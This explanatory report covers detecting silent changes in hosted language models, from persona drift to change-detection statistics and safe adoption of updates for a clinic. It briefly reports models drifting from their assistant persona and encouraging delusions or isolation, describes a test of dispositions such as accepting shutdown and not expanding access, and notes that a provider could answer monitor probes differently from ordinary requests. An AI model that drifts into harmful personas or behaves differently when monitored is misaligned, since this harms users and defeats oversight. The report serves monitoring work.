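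The latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of drift. Practical questions could bring a model back toward the assistant end. Drift did not always lead to harm, since a model can play a harmless character. But replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, and in some simulated conversations, models that had moved far from that end encouraged delusions or isolation.

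The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis. If a model's activations h are at a position a below τ, the software replaces them with h + (τ − a)v, where v is the axis. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make two of the models adopt harmful characters, and it did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. The evidence for long conversations is limited to a handful of replays in which the capped model gave safer replies. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use the method.

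In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real programming sessions at various points and asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of equal length. In one long session, 17 of 23 models sounded noticeably less like they usually do after the real material than after the meaningless text. For example, some named a favourite instead of denying that they had one. The shift appeared early and did not steadily grow. One short reminder largely reversed it, perhaps because any new instruction resets a model's style. The size of the effect is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even about its direction when the team averaged over 57 sessions.

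Starting a new session also has a drawback. Ding and colleagues found that a session's history helped models make the right next tool call, apparently because it contained file names and error messages needed for the task. A programmer who starts a new session should carry those details over.

### What stored memory adds

Some assistants save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. If the summariser has saved a note that the clinic likes short summaries, that note may affect every later summary. Leins and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which more interaction context could make models more likely to agree with the user.

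Long histories can also make it harder for a model to find the right fact. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested personal agents that answer from accumulated text and images. The leading commercial models were stable, while open models declined much more. Condensing the history did not reliably help. Two small Qwen models partly recovered afterwards, but a larger one continued to decline. Ding and colleagues likewise found that drift was almost unchanged after sessions were condensed, based on 169 instances. Switching memory off, or deleting notes that no longer apply, is a more direct way to remove an unwanted influence.

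### Telling drift from an update

A doctor who sees only a bad summary can't tell these causes apart. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent provider updates, changes in inputs and overfull contexts as separate forms of model drift. The clinic can start to separate them if it has kept old notes with their summaries. It should rerun those notes several times in a fresh session, with memory off and the original settings, then do the same with new notes.

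| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Old notes now get clearly different summaries | An update, or another change on the provider's side |
| Old notes get the same quality as before, but new notes get poor summaries | A change in the notes |
| A note gets a good summary in a fresh session and a poor one in a long session or with memory on | The conversation or the stored memory |
| Summaries are as before, but doctors now find them inadequate | A change in what counts as a good summary |

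This check is exact for the VA's algorithm because the same inputs and formula always give the same score, but the clinic has to allow for variation between runs when it checks a language model.

Testing in a fresh session can also miss the effects of an update. The 2026 memory bug in Claude Code affected only people who returned to a session after more than an hour, so repeating old requests in new sessions would not have revealed it. To catch such a fault, the clinic would need to save some long conversations in full, including the system's replies, and recreate the conditions in which staff use them, including idle time. If the same history once led to a good answer and now repeatedly leads to a bad one, the conversation alone cannot explain the difference.

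## Detecting changes from outside the provider

A clinic that reruns its old notes will find some differences even if the provider has changed nothing, because sampling and rounding both make a model's answers vary. The clinic has to know how much the unchanged system varies before it can recognise a change.

Suppose the clinic has 500 yes-or-no questions about its old notes, such as whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, and knows from repeated runs that about 5% of the answers differ from one run to the next. If the system has not changed when the clinic asks again a month later, it should expect about 25 answers to differ, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 5. Thirty would be one standard deviation above the expected number, which could easily be chance, but 60 would be seven above, which is strong evidence of a change.

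If the 5% figure comes from a single rerun in which 25 answers changed, the true rate could be from about 3% to 7%. A rerun a few minutes later may also miss variation that appears only when the servers are busy or requests go to other machines. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about three percentage points between server instances. The clinic should therefore spread its baseline runs over different hours and days. The formula also assumes that answers change independently, so ten questions about one ambiguous note should not count as ten pieces of evidence.

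### False alarms from checking often

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines a common way of monitoring AI systems that grade other systems' answers, in which a company repeats such a test on its latest results whenever a new result arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed.

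*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compares several standard drift detectors over 30 days without any drift. One of them, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day when it had fewer than 200 samples. Another rarely raised a false alarm at 200 samples but missed almost all cases of strong drift.

Statisticians have a remedy that lets people check as often as they like. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each check. The factor is large when the results look unlike the baseline, but if nothing has changed, the score's expected value never exceeds 1. The chance that an unchanged system's score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20, however many times anyone checks.

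### Repeating a benchmark

The most familiar way to look for a change is to repeat a set of questions with known answers at intervals and compare the scores. Anyone who can send requests can do this, but real changes often have little effect on the scores. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared open models with quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantised version 77.8%, while both versions of Gemma-2-9B scored 71.9%. On a harder science test, the quantised Llama did better than the original. A few differences were larger, such as a fall from 20.4% to 15.2% for a smaller Llama model on mathematics.

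A lower score is also hard to interpret if the provider does not disclose the temperature, because a higher temperature can reduce accuracy too. Asking the model to identify itself does not help much. Answers from the models Cai and colleagues questioned usually identified the family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantisation got a reliable answer.

Repeating benchmarks is also expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

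### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of text instead of scores, so nobody has to know the right answers. They ask a model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collect ten continuations of each. They do the same with a reference, which can be the same service at an earlier date or a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, they count the positions at which the two texts match. The test statistic is

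average matches between two old texts + average matches between two new texts − 2 × average matches between an old text and a new one.

If two old texts match in 12 places on average, two new ones also match in 12, and an old and a new one match in only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. To judge whether 6 is large, the software runs a permutation test, in which it pools all the texts, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, many times over. If random splits almost never produce a value of 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

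At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When the researchers gave a model a little extra training on programming, the test could often detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one of nine companies. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model were about as far from those of Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded that company.

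Cai and colleagues had less success with the same kind of test. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, its detection rate was usually below 20%. They also warn that differences in serving software can make the test report a change even when the weights are the same.

Later systems adapted the idea for regular use. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint every few hours. For each fingerprint, it sends 800 requests that get answers of a few tokens. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, measures how far they are from the baseline, and adds the evidence to a running score. In tests, it detected a new model version, a quantised model and different serving software at the next fingerprint, but it took 18 fingerprints to detect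 a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Stability Monitor also followed one open model, Kimi K2, at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint counted as a change. In December an alert correctly signalled a change at another provider, Parasail, although nobody had updated the model. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

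A much cheaper test suits customers who reach a model through a relay, a company that forwards requests to other companies' models and might substitute a cheaper one. Models asked to pick a number "at random" tend to give some numbers more often than others, and the most common numbers differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five such questions and 250 requests, then compare how often each answer occurs with how often it occurs at a trusted endpoint. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including some within the same family. However, an endpoint serving the right model could also fail because a setting had changed, and the test cannot distinguish this from a substitution.

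### Reading the probabilities behind the text

The text of an answer shows which tokens the software picked, but not how probable the alternatives were. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading tokens. Changes in the weights that are too small to alter the text still shift these numbers.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", the shortest prompt they could find, and request one token of output. They record the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. Rounding makes these values fluctuate, so they repeat the request and average each token's log-probability. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages. For example, if one token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, the statistic is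 (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. They then use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, adding random noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero. The table gives the cost of one test at GPT-4.1's prices, based on the number of tokens each method needs. The overall score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

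| Method | Cost of one test | Overall score | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 75 cents | 0.88 | 1/16 |
| Model equality testing | 33 cents | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.03 cents | 0.92 | 1/1,024 or less |

Model equality testing did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own study, probably because many of these changes were far smaller. Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions had such similar overall scores that the difference could be chance, but log-probability tracking was clearly better on the smallest changes. It could detect a single step of further training on one example. All three methods had trouble detecting further training that only adjusted a small add-on, which changes the model much less.

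### Four months of hourly checks

Requests were cheap enough for Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses and compared each set of 24 hourly results with the next. Because nobody could tell them when a real change had happened, they counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They set this strict threshold to avoid false alarms from noisy endpoints.

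They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because the published weights do not change. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that does not fully explain their share of the changes. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in a combined 11 years of tracking, compared with 34 in about 32 years at the other seven providers. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated snapshot of GPT-4o tracked for about six months, had none.

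In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes they had found so far. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases therefore remain suspected changes, though shifts so large are unlikely to be due to chance. The strict threshold would have missed many smaller changes.

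Some of the 37 changes may have made no difference to customers. On one endpoint at Chutes, the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. Two of the changes appeared on the free and paid versions of the same model, so they are not separate events.

The main obstacle is access. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that four of the 11 providers they checked, including Anthropic and Amazon, returned none. Access can also end without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

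### Prompts on which two answers tie

A second method from the same group needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word. At a very low temperature, tiny changes to the model strongly affect the answers to these prompts. If two tokens are tied and the temperature is 0.01, each appears half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.05, its probability rises to 99.3%. On an ordinary prompt where that token already leads by one point, the same update has no visible effect.

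The method works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that give more than one answer.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times, to record how often each answer normally appears.
3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. Compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones. The test statistic is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two sets of answers have nothing in common, averaged over the prompts.

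If a prompt used to produce two answers about equally often and now always produces the same one, the two are probably no longer equally likely, which suggests the model has changed. Checking for this every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, or 0.025 cents per check. On altered versions of nine open models, this method scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training. At the same cost, the next-best method that uses only text scored 0.61.

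Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. This rate is higher than in the four-month study, but the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds. One of the eight changes coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

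The method does not work everywhere, as the researchers found border inputs on only 78% of 131 endpoints. On two others, the service hid the model's reasoning, so outsiders could not see its first word. After a change, the user may have to look for new border inputs, because the old ties may have broken. The field tests also left out expensive models, and some of the newest reasoning models do not let customers set the temperature. If a provider made its arithmetic fully repeatable, the ties would no longer produce varying answers at temperature zero, but then a different answer to an identical request would itself be evidence of a change.

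### Checking against a trusted copy

Users of an open-weight model can run their own copy and compare its outputs with the provider's. Exact matching fails because rounding differences can change the output even when the model is the same. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding, they never got exactly the same outputs as from their own copy.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) avoids this problem by checking one token at a time. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the service's answer and computes which token that copy would have picked at each position with the same random seed. Over 98% of tokens match when the service runs the advertised model correctly, and where they differ, the service's token is usually a close second choice for the trusted copy. A quantised or faulty model produces more and larger differences. About 300 tokens were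 enough to identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly. Customers can use the method without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a shared seed. They cannot use it on Claude or GPT-6, because those models' weights are secret and customers cannot run a trusted copy.

When a model's weights are secret, Cai and colleagues suggest using special hardware that certifies which model and code it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, and customers have to trust the chip maker.

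### Measuring a change in disposition

The cheap methods can show that something has changed, but not whether the system has become less safe. In October 2026 Kaplan published a test of disposition, by which he means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown, or passing up chances to expand its own access. For two of these tendencies he wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another AI model classified the answers. To test refusal of dangerous requests, he used 35 questions from an existing benchmark.

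Kaplan compares his instrument to a laboratory scale, which people check against itself and against known weights before they trust it. For the first check, a no-change control, the same model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise. Across 40 versions of two small models, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. For the second check, he used the copies he had trained on measured amounts of harmful medical advice as the known weights.

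The instrument's stated resolution is the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for a model that reasoned before answering and between 6.5 and 11 points for models that did not. For harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions. A better AI grader would hardly help, since the grader caused at most 16% of the noise.

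A report of "no change" means little unless it states how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose the summariser omits an allergy from 1% of summaries, and an update raises this to 2%. The clinic would need to check about 2,300 notes from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If it checked 300 of each and found no significant difference, the rate could still have doubled. When Kaplan finds no change, he therefore reports how large a change he could have missed. For the copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice, that limit was 3 points on self-interest with reasoning on. The limit doesn't apply with reasoning off, where the same copy scored 30 points lower.

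Averages can also hide a change in disposition. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, harmful training moved the overall score by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18.

Kaplan argues that the grader need not be as capable as the model it grades, because its biases cancel out if it grades both versions the same way. This requires the grader to stay the same. But as *Who Drifted* points out, the grader is often a commercial model too, and its provider may update it silently. If the clinic used such a grader to score summaries, a falling score could mean worse summaries or a stricter grader. The clinic could find out which by having the grader rescore a saved set of old summaries. Kaplan has tried his instrument only on two small open models that he changed deliberately, not on a provider's update.

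### What a detector can miss

A statistically clear change may not matter to the user, because two endpoints can produce very different text and perform equally well. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in how well they solved programming problems. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference. When Parasail moved to new hardware, its customers may have noticed nothing.

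A harmful change can also go undetected because the probes do not test the behaviour it affects. A monitor that sends "x" and reads one token would have missed the memory bug in Claude Code's resumed sessions. Changes that affect only some requests are hard to detect for the same reason. When Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, fifteen randomly routed requests would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one sent to the wrong server. At the fault's peak of 16%, the chance would have been 93%. A provider could also recognise a monitor's probes and answer them differently from ordinary requests.

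The clinic has a further difficulty because it rents a finished product. Monitoring the underlying model would not detect a new sentence in the vendor's system prompt. Only tests run through the vendor's product cover everything that shapes a summary, and the contract may not allow them. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their cheap method as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. The clinic could use public monitoring of the underlying model in the same way, rerunning its saved notes whenever an alarm goes off. It should also rerun them on a regular schedule to catch changes made by the vendor.

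## Testing before adopting an update, and keeping the old version

Doctors may already have used summaries from the changed system by the time an alarm prompts the clinic to rerun its notes. If the vendor lets the clinic choose when to switch, staff can test a new version first and keep the old one until they are satisfied. They need more testing to rule out rarer failures.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

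Suppose every summary has the same unknown probability p of containing a serious error, and an error in one summary makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability that n summaries contain no errors is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

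When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 95% confidence, 300 clean summaries support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. One error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

The runs have to be independent and typical of later work. Ten summaries of each of 300 notes do not count as 3,000 tests, because repeated summaries of the same note do not show how the system will handle a new one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, similarly call the assumption of independence approximate at best for cars, whose software makes one decision after another in the same traffic.

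Updates limit how much evidence a clinic can gather about any one version of an agent. Suppose the clinic's booking agent handles 20 tasks a day and the provider updates it every 60 days. Each version completes 1,200 tasks, so even if it never fails, the clinic can only claim a failure rate below 0.25%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% would take 150 days without a failure. Ten years without a failure would add up to 73,000 tasks, which together would support a rate below about 0.004%, but the clinic can never claim better than 0.25% if the evidence restarts with every update.

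The clinic can run 3,000 old notes through the new version of a summariser overnight, so it doesn't have to wait for new notes to test it. But someone then has to compare each summary with its note. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, for every update.

### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced a much harder version of this problem, because regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see a single copy fail, and 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

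Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. By the same formula, a program that has handled 1,200 bookings without a failure has an 80% chance of handling the next 300 without one, and a 50% chance of handling the next 1,200.

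To claim much more, the observer needs other grounds for confidence, such as the supplier's history. If a development method has succeeded all n times it has been used, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after twenty good updates from a vendor, the next has a 1 in 22 chance of being bad. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because successive projects are less alike than the formula assumes.

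They are also wary of repairs. A fix can make a program worse by any amount, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. In some large programs, engineers eventually reached a point where the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

A clinic doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and the limits of testing vary between systems. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the method of judging answers could be trusted. The clinic is in the same position, since producing 3,000 summaries takes little effort but judging them takes six weeks.

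### How much of the old record carries over

The clinic could avoid some of that work if the old version's record counted as evidence for the new one. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows this only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. An old record is still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

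Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that it is over-optimistic to assess a new version by starting with what was learned from the old version's record, assuming the new version is at least as good, and then adding the new test results. This is true even when the new version is certain to be better.

Suppose, for example, that staff think there is a 90% chance that the old version never omits an allergy and a 10% chance that it omits half of them. A few dozen summaries with no omissions would rule out the second possibility. If the fault exists, an update then reduces it to one omission in 1,000 allergies. The new version is no worse than the old one, but its fault would be harder to find, because a system with the milder fault would still produce 300 clean summaries 74% of the time. Staff who still assumed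 that a faulty version would omit half of all allergies would be almost sure after 300 clean summaries that the new version was perfect, when there would still be an 8% chance that it had the milder fault.

Even slight doubt about an update can outweigh the old version's good record. Littlewood and colleagues show that if the old version's failure rate is known to be a, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected failure rate could be as high as 1 − c(1 − a). With a at 0.1% and c at 95%, that is 5.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt, because the assessor cannot yet rule out that the new version always fails. A short test would rule out that extreme case, so even a little new testing is far more useful than none.

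Both studies use conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. In the conservative version, she states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the calculation gives the lowest confidence compatible with them.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that has driven in one city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one traffic scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. She wants to claim that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, her confidence in that claim is at least 84.4% if she ignores the winter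 record, and at least 89.9% if she counts 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

At that rate, 50 days of clean work by the booking agent would replace six days of testing. But the car's software stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The rate for a new model could well be lower, because retraining can change behaviour on any task.

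A longer record does not always help, either. In an example by Salako and colleagues, driving more clean miles in one city at first reduces the number of clean miles a car needs in a second city, but beyond some point that number rises without limit. A very long clean record suggests that the car was almost perfect in the first city, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that it is much worse in the second. She can avoid this only if she has evidence for a more precise belief about how the two cities are related.

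The reason for expecting an improvement matters as much as the length of the old system's record. Salako and colleagues regard adding an independent safety monitor as a strong reason, because the new system then fails only on some of the occasions when the old one would have. If the summariser's vendor keeps the same model and adds a separate program that sends any summary that omits an allergy to a person, most of the old record still applies. If the vendor replaces the weights, the clinic has only a general expectation that newer models are better, so it should rely mainly on new tests.

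### A procedure for adopting an update

The clinic needs a fixed version to compare with the new one, so the vendor has to pin a snapshot of the model instead of using an alias. The vendor should also save the system prompt and settings, and staff should record which version produced each summary. When staff find an error, they should record its type, such as "omitted an allergy", rather than just "bad summary". Salako and Muhammad found that logs which record failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

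The next step is the regression suite, a fixed set of cases that staff rerun after each change. The clinic might choose 200 old notes at random and add 100 that are difficult or once caused an error. It can use the random notes to estimate the error rate on ordinary work. The difficult notes are better for finding faults, but the clinic can't count them towards the rule of three because they aren't typical.

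Each note needs several runs. If a fault appears in one summary in five, five runs will miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs will miss it 11% of the time. Staff should then compare the versions note by note, since an average can hide negative flips. Suppose the old version gets a note right in all five runs and the new one in only two. If the versions are equally good and succeed in seven of the ten runs between them, the old version will still get all five of its runs right 8% of the time. Across 300 notes, a few such splits could easily occur by chance, so staff should rerun those notes before blaming the update.

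Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend changing one thing at a time, starting by testing the new model with the old prompts. Their advice draws on practice at the consultancy Thoughtworks, not on an experiment. Teams often rewrite their prompts when they adopt a new model and test only the combination, so they can't tell which change caused a fault. Badagi and colleagues add that one request may pass through several prompts, for example to check its safety, search for documents and format the answer, and that a new model may respond differently to any of them.

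If the new version passes, the clinic can run it in parallel with the old one, so that both summarise each new note but doctors see only the old version's summary. This tests the update on current notes, including those with new abbreviations that the saved notes lack. Staff can save time by reading only the notes on which the two versions disagree about an allergy, a drug or a dose. In the earlier example of an update that fixed 60 notes in 1,000 and broke 40, they would read about 100 notes and could find every new error.

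They would miss the 40 notes that both versions got wrong. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which even programs written by separate teams failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two models from one company probably share more weaknesses than those programs did. Parallel running also suits summarisers better than agents, because if both agents acted, they would book each patient twice. The new agent can therefore only propose bookings, and nobody sees how it would have handled the results.

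After that, the clinic can let doctors use the new version for some notes and gradually increase the share. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 900 clean runs give a 90% chance that the next 100 will be clean, so the clinic can reasonably extend use in proportion to the record. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops this idea for self-driving cars. A company keeps early use small, makes a cautious prediction about safety for a limited period ahead, and extends use as the safe record grows.

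Staged release works best on a large scale. If the clinic gave a new booking agent a tenth of its 20 daily tasks, the agent would need 150 days to complete 300. A vendor serving 1,000 such clinics could reach 300 within two days by giving the agent 1% of their tasks. Starting with the easiest cases is safer, but it produces evidence only about easy cases.

Finally, the clinic should decide in advance which errors would make it return to the old version, and check that the vendor can still switch back. Switching back does not undo what the new version has done. Appointments it made stay in the calendar, and notes it saved to memory may still influence the old version. A record of which version made each entry at least lets staff find these appointments and notes.

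### Contracts, risk categories and gates

Someone also has to decide which results are good enough. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a framework with three parts for companies that build on rented models:

- Production contracts are written rules for the system's behaviour, each with a measurable threshold.
- A regression suite groups its test cases by the risk they represent, and each group gets its own score.
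- Compatibility gates compare those scores with the thresholds. If any group falls short, the company reviews the update before adopting it.

In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format every structured answer correctly and commit no security violations. Better database code cannot make up for a security violation, whereas it could if the scores were averaged. The clinic's contract might require that no summary omit a recorded allergy, that every dose match the note, and that at least 95% of summaries fit on one screen.

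According to Chishti and colleagues, Ma, Yang and Kästner had already found in 2023 that silent updates often made existing prompts work less well. Ma and colleagues recommended regression testing and version control, but did not give a procedure that a company could follow.

Chishti and colleagues tested their framework on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand in the web interface. Database and login code stayed fairly stable from model to model, while structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Such faults could break a company's software even if the average score rose.

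This shows that the method can find differences between named models, but it is little evidence that it can detect silent updates. One function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a silent change to the infrastructure. Ordinary run-to-run variation, which they report elsewhere in their results, could explain the change equally well.

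They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A strict threshold such as "no violations" gives weak assurance on a small test. With 25 prompts in three categories, each category has about eight, and a system with a failure rate of up to about 30% could plausibly pass all eight. On a large suite, the same rule can reject a system that has not changed. If the clinic's current summariser makes a serious error in 1% of summaries, it has a 95% chance of making at least one in 300 summaries. A sensible gate would have a person review any omitted allergy, and would compare the two versions' error rates before rejecting the new one.

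A gate also works only if the deployer can refuse the update. If the provider changes the system behind an alias, the clinic learns of a failure only after the switch, and can then only change its prompts or stop using the tool.

### What a passed test leaves open

A regression suite tests only for failures that someone thought of, which is why testing missed GPT-4o's sycophancy and the harm from Claude Code's word limit. Chishti and colleagues note that testers of ordinary software have systematic ways to cover a program's possible inputs, but that no comparable method exists for requests in plain language. The clinic can add a case to its suite after every new kind of error, but this protects only later patients.

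A test suite also becomes less informative if the vendor adjusts its prompts until every case passes. The clinic can hold back some notes and use them only for the final decision.

Many companies use a second language model to grade the results, because it can check 3,000 summaries far more cheaply than a doctor can. But the grader can also change without notice, and the provider will eventually retire even a pinned version. Before then, the clinic should have the old grader and its replacement score the same saved summaries, including some that doctors have checked.

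Pinning a version does not always freeze the layers around the weights, so a test result applies only to the deployed system on the day of the test. The clinic therefore has to keep rerunning its tests on schedule even when it has accepted no update, though a small part of the suite may be enough.

### When the provider retires the old version

A pinned version is usually available only for a limited time. Badagi and colleagues report that providers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release. In line with this, OpenAI plans to shut down its 7 August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini on 10 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had pinned that snapshot asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the shutdown. If it did, switching to the alias would keep the customer's software running, but on a version the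 customer had not tested.

Providers differ in how much notice they give before shutting down a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI gave six months' notice for an image model that it shut down on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives a minimum of three months for specialised variants, such as those for chat or programming, and as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or legal concerns can shorten either period. With 60 days' notice, the clinic could run a new booking agent alongside the old one for 1,200 tasks. Even with no failures, that test would support only the claim that the new agent's failure rate is below 0.25%.

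A customer who reaches a model through another company may have less time. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 from its own API on 15 June 2026, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the model's removal from Snowflake's data platform for 1 May. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow still using Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after 15 June.

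Microsoft handled the retirement of GPT-4o on its Azure cloud differently. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party monitor, lists automatic upgrades for standard deployments from 9 March 2026 and a retirement date of 31 March. An automatic upgrade keeps the service running, which matters if a stoppage would be dangerous. For the clinic, an error message would often be safer, because staff would notice it and could write summaries themselves until they had tested the replacement.

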